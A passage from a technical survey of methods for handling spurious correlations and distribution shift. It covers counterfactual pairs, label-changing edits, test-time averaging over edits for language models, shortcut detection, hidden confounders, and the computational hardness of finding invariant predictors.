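In the numerical example, one pair is enough to show that the weight on Z must be zero, because subtracting (C = 1, Z = 0) from (C = 1, Z = 1) gives (0, 1).

If the two inputs in each pair differed only in the spurious variable, we could bar the predictor from using every direction in which they differ. But real pairs also differ by accident. For example, a patient may move slightly between two X-rays. The differences from a hundred noisy pairs will usually span a hundred directions if the input has that many, and barring all of them would also remove useful information.

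For logistic regression, the method's guarantee is

test loss ≤ training loss + ‖θ‖ · √(λ₁ · d² + λ_{s+1})

Here λ₁, λ₂, … measure how far the test data have moved along each truly spurious direction, in decreasing order. The number s is the smaller of r and the number of spurious directions, and d measures the error in the first s estimated directions. If r is too small, λ_{s+1} stays positive because the predictor can still use a direction along which the data move. Making r too large reduces λ_{s+1} to zero but raises the training loss. Setting r to zero gives ordinary training, and the added term then grows without limit as the shift gets larger.

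The proof assumes a linear causal model in which environments differ only in variables that do not cause the label, directly or indirectly. In simulations with 20 spurious directions, 20 perfect pairs were enough to reach the best possible accuracy, and noisy pairs worked best with r near 20 unless the noise was large.

Bai and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on top of CLIP, a pretrained image model that they left unchanged. On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 9.3% for ordinary training. But LISA, which trains on mixtures of existing images and needs no counterfactual pairs, also reached 69.3%. On birds pasted onto land or water, accuracy in the worst group rose from 78.1% to 81.2%, while accuracy on data like the training data fell from 88.5% to 86.4%.

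The quality of the pairs mattered far more than the choice between these methods. Pairing bird images at random reduced worst-group accuracy to 26.9%, and pairing each image with its nearest neighbour reduced it to 52.1%. Both results are much worse than using no pairs, presumably because the paired images also differed in features of the birds themselves.

### Correcting the gradient of a whole network

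Noisy Counterfactual Matching cannot improve the features it starts from. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs to train all the layers of a network, with two updates in each training step.

1. **Correction.** For both versions of an input, compute how much each feature contributes to the score of each class. Change the network so that these contributions become more alike. A second term keeps inputs with different labels at least a fixed distance apart, since otherwise the network could succeed by treating all inputs alike.
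2. **Task.** Follow the gradient of the ordinary classification loss, but limit its length. If the share of pairs whose two versions get different predicted classes reaches a threshold τ, make this gradient a fixed fraction of the length of the correction. If the share is below τ, let it be up to about twice as long as the correction.

Surner and colleagues prove that while too many pairs disagree, the loss used for the correction falls at every step. The proof assumes a small enough learning rate and a smooth, convex loss. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so they expect the result to apply mainly near local minima.

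The threshold is also a loose test of invariance because it is based only on changes in the predicted class. If changing Z moves a predictor's probability between 90% and 63%, the predicted class never changes, so the predictor meets any threshold. The correction would still apply to this predictor, but the looser limit would apply to the task gradient.

Pairs help most when some combinations of label and Z never occur in training. In one bird dataset, every waterbird appeared over water and every land bird over land, so reweighting could not help. Training with 124 pairs made by swapping backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 37.9% for ordinary training and 56.7% for the best competing method, which uses language to guide the network's attention.

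On Colored MNIST, training with 40 recoloured pairs gave 67.6% accuracy and training with 1,208 pairs gave 72.8%, close to the 73.1% of a network trained on grey images. The 72.8% is higher than the 69.3% from Noisy Counterfactual Matching, but the two experiments used different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient correction.

The results were weaker on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify blond hair and gender was the spurious variable. The researchers used an image generator to change each person's gender while preserving hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, but it varied widely between runs, and Group DRO reached 88.9% using recorded group labels. Changing a person's apparent gender often changed the hairstyle too, and generated pictures differ from real photographs in other ways, so the network learned to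 ignore some features it should have used.

### Edits that change the label instead

The pairs above keep the label and change Z. Another approach changes the label and leaves everything else alone, so nobody needs to know what Z is. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), crowd workers took sentence pairs like those in MNLI and made the smallest edit that would change the relation between the two sentences.

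In the numerical example, flipping Y and C but not Z works just as well as editing Z. Z then agrees with Y in 10% of the edited cases, which again makes the agreement 50% overall.

In the first experiments, a classifier trained on 8,300 original and edited examples was 67.1% accurate on edited test examples, compared with 55.4% for one trained on 8,300 unedited examples. The classifier trained on both kinds was less accurate on unedited test examples, at 73.5% compared with 77.8%. The edited test examples came from the same editing exercise as the training examples, so the gain on them may not carry over to other data.

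Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this on MNLI, whose sentences come from a wider range of sources. Training on the edited data gave no better accuracy than training on the same amount of unedited data. On sentences with an irrelevant "and false is not true" at the end, the classifier trained on edited data did worse than one trained on only the 1,700 examples from which the edits started. Minimal edits also repeat most of the original wording, so the edited dataset had only about 70% as many distinct four-word phrases as the unedited one.

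Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a convincing explanation. Take the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Only the verb predicts the label in this pair, so a simple word-count model gives every other word zero weight. The model then fails when someone changes "two" to "three" instead. The number of children also affects whether the sentence is true, but in the edited pair it predicts the label no better than Z does.

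For a linear model with normally distributed features, it has been proved that training recovers the predictor that ignores the spurious features if the edits change every core feature by the right amount, but that the result can be worse than with no edits if they change only some core features. When the core and spurious features are equally informative, the result is worse if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core signal, measured by the squared distance between the class averages.

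Experiments with a language model showed the same problem. A model trained on edits that only insert words was 55.0% accurate on edits that add or remove a negation, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on the same number of unedited examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the training data included more kinds of edit, with the amount of data held fixed.

Later work also supports using varied edits. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) found that a diverse set of edits reduced the unintended bias that edited data can introduce into detectors of sexism and hate speech. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), sentiment classifiers trained with machine-generated edits that went beyond minimal changes did better on most out-of-domain tests than even those trained with the crowd workers' edits.

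Language models now make such edits easy to produce. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) prompts a model to write a new first sentence that gives the pair a chosen label, without changing the second sentence. The same second sentence then appears with different labels, so a classifier can't rely on clues in that sentence alone to predict the label.

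A generator can also be used to search for the spurious feature. Like the method that did best in Delzer and Bender's comparison, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) relies on a human or automatic teacher to judge edited images. If the teacher decides that an edit towards another class changed only irrelevant features, the edited image goes into the training data with its original label. This combines the advantages of both kinds of edit, since nobody has to name Z beforehand and the core features stay intact, but it depends on the teacher's judgement.

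### Averaging over edits at prediction time

Someone who uses a language model built by somebody else may be unable to retrain it. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Katie Matton and colleagues edit the input text without changing the model. They aim for the best risk-invariant predictor in an anti-causal problem with a known Z.

The method needs an editor τ, usually another language model, which takes a text x and returns a version τ(x, z) with Z set to z and everything else unchanged. For a biography, it would produce a version about a man and a version about a woman. The original model M predicts the label from each version, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

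f(x) = Σ_z w_z(x) · M(τ(x, z))

If the editor is perfect and the weights don't depend on the value of Z in the original text, f is risk-invariant. It is also counterfactually invariant, because a biography and its gender-swapped version lead to the same set of edits and the same average.

The best weights are w_z = P(Z = z | core content) in the training distribution. This follows from the law of total probability. If M gives the correct training probabilities, then

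Σ_z P(Z = z | core) · P(Y = 1 | core, Z = z) = P(Y = 1 | core)

and the right-hand side is the best prediction from the core content alone.

In the numerical example, take a case with C = 1. The training predictor gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.973 if Z = 1 and 0.308 if Z = 0. Among training cases with C = 1, 74% have Z = 1. The optimal average is therefore

0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.80

which is what C alone implies. Equal weights give (0.973 + 0.308)/2, or about 0.64. For C = 0, the two averages are 0.20 and 0.36.

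Equal weights therefore make the prediction too cautious but keep the cases in the right order. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights do this. Since Z and the core content are independent given Y,

log-odds of M(τ(x, z)) = log-odds of the best prediction + λ(z)

where λ(z) = log [P(Z = z | Y = 1) / P(Z = z | Y = 0)]. In the example, setting Z to 1 adds log 9 to the log-odds, and setting it to 0 subtracts the same amount. Every edited prediction rises whenever the best prediction rises, and so does any average with fixed weights. It therefore has the same AUROC as the best risk-invariant predictor.

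Putting the predictions in the right order may not be enough for a yes-or-no decision. If we put all the weight on Z = 1, the predictions are 0.973 for C = 1 and 0.692 for C = 0. The order is correct, but with the usual 50% cutoff we would always predict Y = 1.

### Estimating the weights without training data

The optimal weights depend on the training distribution, which the user can't see. But the user may be able to recover the weights from the probabilities a language model assigns to texts. If 37% of training texts have C = 1 and Z = 1, and 13% have C = 1 and Z = 0, then dividing 0.37 by the total, 0.50, gives the required weight of 0.74. Model-weighted averaging does the same calculation with the probabilities the model assigns to the edited texts.

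This works only if the model has learned how common the texts were in training, and if the edits are equally natural. An editor that makes one gender's biographies longer or clumsier will lower their probability for reasons unrelated to the label. Matton and colleagues therefore use three tests on a batch of unlabelled texts. They fall back on equal weights if any of the following is true:

- **The shortcut is weak.** Changing Z moves the log-odds by less than 0.5 on average, so the choice of weights hardly matters.
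- **The weights have collapsed.** The typical text gives more than 80% of the weight to the same value of Z.
- **The model's two kinds of probability don't match.** If the classifier associates men with attorneys, the male version should get more weight when the rest of the biography sounds like an attorney's. The test requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

It makes sense to prefer equal weights because, in theory, they worsen only calibration, whereas wrong weights that vary from text to text can also worsen the ranking.

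### Results with six language models

Matton and colleagues tested the method on six open-weight models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, where Z was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. The other was to decide from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, where Z was the person's gender. They fine-tuned the models on data in which Z strongly predicted the label (for example, 95% of attorneys were men and 95% of paralegals were women), then tested them on data with the association reversed. They trained some models to predict the whole text as well as the label, and others to predict only the label.

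The table gives AUROC on the reversed test data, averaged over the six models.

| Prediction method | Maths, text and label | Occupation, text and label | Maths, label only | Occupation, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original text | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| model's weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| weights chosen by the tests | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
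| retraining on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

Averaging over edits removed most of the damage in every column. The model's own weights were better than equal weights only where the model had learned to predict the text, as the theory implies. The three tests detected this difference without using information about how the models had been trained, and selected equal weights for all the models trained only on labels.

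If the assumptions held exactly, no weighting could have a higher AUROC than equal weights, but the model's weights had a higher one. Matton and colleagues suggest that the weights provide a second, indirect prediction of the label, which partly corrects errors in the first. This may also be why the model's weights beat balanced retraining on the maths task in one setting. In the other setting, retraining was much better, at 0.791. A model that has learned to copy the user's opinion may not have learned much about checking solutions, and editing the opinion can't teach it to check them.

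The models also clearly lost calibration. For maths models trained on text and label, equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.700, but only 52% of yes-or-no answers were right.

The method also helped models that had not been fine-tuned. On maths, these models mostly agreed with the user, and their AUROC was 0.113 when the opinions were reversed. Equal weights raised it to 0.609. On occupations, AUROC rose only from 0.762 to 0.792, because these models relied much less on gender.

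The maths edits were exact because they replaced only one sentence. The occupation results may slightly overstate how well the method works. The reversed test set needed 276 biographies of male paralegals, but only 48 usable ones existed, so the researchers made the rest with the same editing procedure that the method uses. Real texts may be harder to edit. The method also requires a separate prediction for each value of Z, and the model-weighted version needs token probabilities that many commercial services don't provide.

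### Checking whether a model uses a suspected shortcut

A pattern can be associated with a label in the data without the classifier relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use generated edits to test whether the classifier does. One language model proposes patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence of an MNLI pair, and writes each as a short piece of code that returns true or false. Statistical tests discard patterns with no reliable link to a label. Another model then edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a third model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls significantly on average, the classifier was using the pattern.

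The edits showed that nine of ten patterns found in MNLI affected BERT and six affected RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining. Having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second affected neither model, although this pattern was strongly associated with contradictions. An analyst looking only at the dataset would have suspected it of being one of the worst shortcuts.

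For film reviews, the procedure found many words associated with positive or negative labels, but removing them hardly changed BERT's predictions. This is desirable, because an edit that removes these words but preserves the sentiment has to express it in other words. Retraining the last layer to be robust to these words did not improve accuracy.

In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. But an edit may change more than the suspected pattern, and the procedure often removes several suspected patterns at once, so the measured effect can exaggerate the role of any one of them. Because the test averages the changes in probability, it can also miss a shortcut whose effects cancel out. Every text is paired with an edited version, so an analyst can catch this by also looking at the size of each change.

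## When ignoring the spurious variable costs accuracy

A perfectly invariant predictor may still be the wrong one to deploy. In the numerical example, predicting Y from C is correct 80% of the time, and predicting Y from Z is correct as often as Z agrees with Y. If the agreement rate is 90% in training but could fall to 10%, C is the safer choice. If the rate will stay between 85% and 95%, ignoring Z lowers accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points with no offsetting benefit.

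Using Z improves predicted probabilities over a wider range of agreement rates. The best training predictor, which uses both C and Z, has a lower cross-entropy than the predictor based on C alone when Z agrees with Y in more than about 74% of cases. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* gives a similar example with cows and camels. If the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs from one source and 70% from another, an invariant method discards the background because its reliability varies, even though it is informative in both sources.

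### When the best invariant predictor is also the safest

Veitch and colleagues consider an analyst who knows only that the deployment data will be causally compatible with the training data. The safest predictor is then the one with the lowest loss in the worst compatible distribution. They prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor is the safest if

- the conditions for their accuracy guarantee under shift hold,
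- the association between Z and Y is purely spurious, and
- there is overlap, meaning that every value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another.

The proof starts from a predictor that gains by using Z. Such a predictor beats the invariant predictor on some combinations of Z and Y. A new selection rule could favour the same values of Z with the opposite labels, where the predictor does worse. Overlap ensures that these opposite combinations exist.

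The result fails in general because an invariant predictor also discards the mixed part of the input, which depends on both Z and Y, even where this part would help in every setting. In the counterexample from Veitch and colleagues, Y and Z are binary and the input is X = Y AND Z. X is like a warning light that comes on only if a machine is faulty (Y = 1) and has power (Z = 1). Cutting the power to a faulty machine turns the light off, so an invariant predictor must give the same answer whether the light is on or off, which makes its prediction constant.

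Suppose half of all machines are faulty, and a machine's light is on exactly when the machine is faulty and has power. A light that is on therefore proves a fault. The best constant prediction is a 50% chance of a fault, which has a cross-entropy of 0.69. A rule that predicts a fault with certainty when the light is on, and 50% otherwise, has a loss of 0.38 if 90% of faulty machines have power and 0.66 if only 10% do. Its loss is lower than the constant's unless no faulty machine has power, in which case the two are equal.

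If that extreme is among the possible deployments, the two rules have the same worst case, so the constant is still technically a safest choice. In a second example from Veitch and colleagues, it no longer is. Let Z determine X and X determine Y, so that all three are always equal. A predictor that returns X never makes a mistake in any compatible distribution, but an invariant predictor must still be constant. The association counts as purely spurious under the formal definition, because X adds nothing once we know Z. The example violates overlap, since Z = 1 never occurs with Y = 0.

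### Hidden causes of the label

Ignoring Z can also be costly when the other features leave out something that affects the label. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Shuozhi Zuo and Yixin Wang study a linear example. Written with Z for the non-causal variable, it is

- Y = U + A + noise
- Z = U − A + noise

U, A and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and U is unrecorded. Z has no effect on Y, so a predictor restricted to recorded causes of Y uses only A. But Z is a proxy for U, and the best predictor from A and Z is (3A + Z)/2. The table gives the expected squared error of both predictors, which are fitted to data without any of the listed changes.

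| Change at deployment | A alone | A and Z |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1.5 |
| the mean of U rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| extra noise in Z, with variance 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| extra noise in U, with variance 4 | 6 | 2.5 |

Using Z is a mistake only when something disturbs Z itself. When the cause U changes, Z changes with it, so Z gives the predictor information about U that its other inputs don't.

Changes in the mean of U also break sufficiency, because the average of Y given A moves by the same amount. No set of recorded variables then has a stable relation to Y, so a method that searches for one finds none and predicts a constant, which is even less accurate than using A.

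### Why ordinary training can rival invariant methods

Nastl and Hardt compared predictors on 16 tabular datasets, such as census and medical records. Models that used every available variable did better than models restricted to causal variables, both in familiar settings and in new ones. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden variables like U explain this awkward result.

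Suppose U affects both X and Y, and environments differ in how common each value of U is. In environment e,

P_e(Y | X) = Σ_u P(Y | X, u) · P_e(u | X)

The first factor stays fixed but the second changes, so the relation between the features and the label generally changes too, as does the distribution of X given Y. Neither of the stable relations that invariant methods depend on is then available.

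A small example shows how badly a single predictor can do. Let U be constant within each environment, let X equal U plus noise, and let Y = X − 2U. Within any environment, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But an environment's average X is U and its average Y is −U, so across environments Y falls as X rises. A line fitted to the pooled data slopes the wrong way for every environment. Adding the environment's average X as a second input fixes this because, given enough cases, Y is X minus twice that average. Computing the average in a new environment requires no labels.

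In a simulation of this kind by Reddy and colleagues, ordinary training, invariant risk minimization and Group DRO all learned the wrong direction. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs corrected the direction, and adding a variable caused by U reduced the error further.

Their general theorem is less convincing than the example. It measures success by the mutual information between the label and the prediction, I(Y; Ŷ), which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. When U affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, the theorem states that

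I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the label within an environment, and the second is the information the prediction doesn't use. The formula doesn't reward invariance, so Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn environment-specific relationships. But the formula is correct only if the features carry as much information about the environment after we learn Y as before. If X nearly copies U and Y nearly copies X, then once we know Y, X adds almost no information about the environment, so the formula is wrong.

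They also compared methods on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark whose test data come from settings absent from training. The methods included boosted trees and a standard neural network, which represented ordinary training, and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Familiar data, all variables | New settings, causal variables | New settings, with arguably causal ones added | New settings, all variables |
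|---|---|---|---|---|
| boosted trees | 85.2% | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| standard network | 83.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| invariant risk minimization | 71.2% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 59.7% | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Ordinary training clearly performed best. However, each figure is an average over five randomly chosen settings, which puts methods that need a carefully chosen penalty at a disadvantage. Invariant risk minimization scored 12 points lower than the standard network even on familiar data, which suggests that its penalty was often too strong.

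The evidence that non-causal variables help is weaker than it first looks, because most of the improvement came from adding variables that are arguably causal. Adding the rest improved boosted trees by 0.3 points and worsened the standard network by about half a point. An analyst who restricts a model to variables that are certainly causes may mainly be leaving out other causes.

Reddy and colleagues also tried to measure how common hidden confounding is by estimating I(Y; E | X), the information the environment gives about the label once we know the features. Seven of their eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13. A yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit, so these estimates cannot be right.

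Still, other work supports the view that a model can gain from knowing where a case comes from. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that when the relation between features and label varies across domains, ordinary training on pooled data is suboptimal, and a predictor that also uses information about the domain can do strictly better. In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, Prashant, Khatami and colleagues address a shifting hidden confounder. As Reddy and colleagues describe the method, it trains a separate expert for each value of the confounder, so every value met at deployment must also have occurred in training.

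### Learning when to use a non-causal variable

Zuo and Wang propose to decide afresh in each environment whether a variable like Z deserves to be used. Their method has four steps.

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of variables, using the pooled data from all training environments.
2. Summarise the inputs of each environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
3. Measure the error of every predictor in every training environment, and train a selector, such as a decision tree, to pick a set with low error from the summary alone.
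4. At deployment, compute the summary from a batch of unlabelled inputs and use the set that the selector picks.

In the linear example, extra noise in Z raises its variance but not A's. If the mean of U has not changed, the right rule is to drop Z when its variance exceeds A's by more than 4. The difference is normally 2, and it is 6 in the third row of the table.

But the difference is also 6 in the fourth row, where the extra noise is in U. The two rows have the same distribution of inputs, but dropping Z gives an error of 2 in one and 6 in the other. No rule based on unlabelled inputs can correctly choose whether to drop Z in both. An analyst who cannot rule out either change would do better to keep Z, which gives an error of 2.5 in both rows.

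One experiment tested the method on 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment and four weather measurements as inputs. The method's mean squared error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for least squares on all four variables and 47.4 for invariant causal prediction, which selected no variables and so predicted a constant. But a *contextual* predictor, which lets every coefficient vary with the day's summary, had a lower error of 30.4. Temperature and wind plausibly affect whether people cycle, so this experiment provides little evidence about spurious variables in particular.

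The second test predicted income from census records, with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as environments. Errors were 0.614 for adaptive selection, 0.613 for the contextual predictor and 0.617 for least squares. These differences are small compared with the variation between groups of states. Replacing the learned summary with a fixed one raised the contextual predictor's error to 1.179, mainly because of Alaska, whose inputs looked unlike those of any training state. Adaptive selection's error stayed at 0.615 because the method can only select or reweight variables and cannot extrapolate its coefficients.

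Z must fail at least once in the training data, or the selector cannot learn when to drop it. The selector also needs a batch of cases from the new environment, so it does not work for a single patient at a new hospital.

### Whether the advantage depends on the shift

Defenders of invariance can rightly reply to these results that causal predictors are the safest choice when the possible shifts are varied enough. Zuo and Wang themselves cite an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts leave the spurious correlations intact. If so, invariant predictors should outperform ordinary ones when those correlations break.

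In a simulation from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a predictor that used only shape was less accurate than an ordinarily trained one when colour was a strong clue to the label and the test data resembled the training data. The shape predictor stayed near 85% accuracy however strongly colour was associated with the label. When colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training but 2% of the time in the test, the accuracy of the ordinarily trained predictor fell to 14%.

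In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Yibo Zhou and colleagues varied the strength of the association between bird and background in photographs. When the association was strong, worst-group accuracy was 68% for ordinary training, 74% for invariant risk minimization and 79% for Group DRO. When the association was removed, worst-group accuracy was 84%, 86% and 87%, and all three methods had the same overall accuracy. Invariant risk minimization and Group DRO therefore lose most of their advantage over ordinary training when there is little spurious association.

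*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that its method improves accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on birds and 49.5% on celebrity photographs when the spurious association no longer holds in the target data. These gains only partly support the defenders, because the method uses unlabelled examples from the target. Several older methods that make the distribution of inputs similar across domains did worse than ordinary training, since they can align the backgrounds instead of the birds.

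The reply is therefore right that the ranking depends on the shift, but it does not show that reversals are common. Researchers chose the reversal when they built the reversed datasets, whereas TableShift uses differences between real populations. Neither predicts the shift a hospital will face when it deploys a model next year.

### The cost of finding an invariant predictor

An analyst who does want invariance across environments may not have enough computing power to find it. Gu and colleagues proved that, in linear regression with two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether some set of variables has the same coefficients in both, with at least one coefficient nonzero. No algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every dataset unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

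The proof turns a logic puzzle with k clauses into a regression with 7k + 1 variables. Seven true-or-false combinations of its three parts satisfy a clause such as "v₁ or not v₂ or not v₅", and each combination becomes one variable. In the first environment, all variables are uncorrelated and have a coefficient of 1. In the second, variables are correlated if they contradict each other or belong to the same clause, and choosing two correlated variables together changes their coefficients. The extra variable forces an invariant set to contain exactly one combination per clause, so such a set exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

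Finding an invariant set of variables is computationally hard even if the analyst knows all the correlations exactly, so more data would not help. It is still hard if at most one such set exists, or if an approximate answer would do. But these results cover the worst case. If the true causes are uncorrelated with each other in every environment, the analyst can regress Y on each variable separately and keep those with the same non-zero coefficient in all of them.

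Gu and colleagues turn this shortcut into a practical method. They minimise the pooled squared error plus a penalty

γ · Σ_j w_j · |β_j|

where β_j is the coefficient of variable j and w_j measures how much the best prediction from that variable differs between environments. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary least squares. Under the conditions of the shortcut, a large enough γ gives the invariant solution. Values in between keep some of the predictive power of unstable variables, which suits an analyst who expects moderate shifts. For less convenient data, the weights must compare larger sets of variables, and the computation grows accordingly.

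Zhou and colleagues prove a computational limit by constructing problems in which a polynomial amount of data is enough to identify the one invariant direction that predicts the label. An exhaustive search can find this direction, but if an unproved hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can find it, even approximately. The hypothesis is that it is hard to find a hidden predictive direction that involves only a few of many variables. Well-known conjectures about finding hidden groups in random networks motivate this hypothesis but do not imply it.

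In their model, the label shifts the spurious features by an amount that varies between environments. The amount of data needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ here measures how much the environments differ, so halving the difference quadruples the data needed. In synthetic problems with 20 variables, 4 of them invariant, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times less data than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy. But it had only 4,845 sets to check, and it would be infeasible with a few hundred variables.

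Recording Z largely avoids these difficulties for the problem that Gu and colleagues study, where the analyst has environment labels but does not know which variables are spurious. If Z is recorded and the training data contain all the necessary combinations of Z and Y, the analyst can reweight the data and train normally instead of searching over sets of variables. For a linear model with a standard loss, this training is a single convex problem, which computers solve quickly. The guarantee then depends on causal assumptions, such as that the input reveals the core feature.

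Recording Z does not help with the construction from Zhou and colleagues. The varying spurious signal is a single added column, which is easy to spot because its association with the label differs between environments. After deleting it, the analyst still has to find the hidden direction among the remaining columns, which is the part assumed to be hard. The theorem shows that an accurate invariant predictor can be hard to find, but the prediction task would be hard even without the spurious column.

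In the experiments, recorded labels gave a modest advantage. With 500 coloured digits for training, a method that explicitly suppressed colour reached 74.5% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 72.0% for invariant risk minimization and 69.0% for ordinary training. A model trained on grey images reached 82.0%. With 2,000 digits, the three methods trained on coloured images were within 1.5 points of each other.

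### How to tell which case applies

An analyst should first consider which shifts could occur in deployment. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring each feature's correlation with the label in every available environment and subtracting the lowest value from the highest. If Z agrees with Y 90% of the time in one hospital and 70% in another, its correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.4, while that of C stays at 0.6. A wide range is a sign that the correlation is unstable, but a narrow range is only mildly reassuring, because the hospitals on record may all share a practice that the next one lacks. Knowing why the association exists is better evidence. A metal token on an X-ray predicts pneumonia only because of how certain hospitals work, so the association can be expected to fail at a new hospital.

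The choice of criterion also depends on whether Z can affect Y. In the helpfulness problem, sentiment affects votes through the length of the review, so a counterfactually invariant predictor must ignore length. Someone who only wants accurate predictions should not require counterfactual invariance. Sufficiency across websites would let the predictor use length, provided that readers everywhere respond to it in the same way and no hidden cause interferes. Someone who objects to any influence of Z, as a lender might with race, may accept the lower accuracy but should measure the loss.

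Finally, ignoring Z can reduce accuracy if Z will be known at deployment, because a predictor that uses Z could adapt to changes in how Z relates to Y. In the numerical example, C and Z agree in 74% of cases when Z agrees with Y 90% of the time, and in 26% of cases when Z agrees with Y 10% of the time. Anyone who sees 26% agreement in unlabelled data, and trusts that C is still right 80% of the time, can predict the opposite of Z and be right 90% of the time. The invariant predictor would still be right 80% of the time.

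Trusting C to stay reliable is the weak point. Suppose C and Z agree in 62% of cases at a new hospital. Z may now match the label only 70% of the time, in which case the model should follow C. Or Z may be as reliable as before while C has dropped to 65%, perhaps because of a worse scanner, in which case the model should follow Z. The unlabelled data look the same either way, but a hundred labelled cases from the new hospital would usually be enough to tell which has happened.
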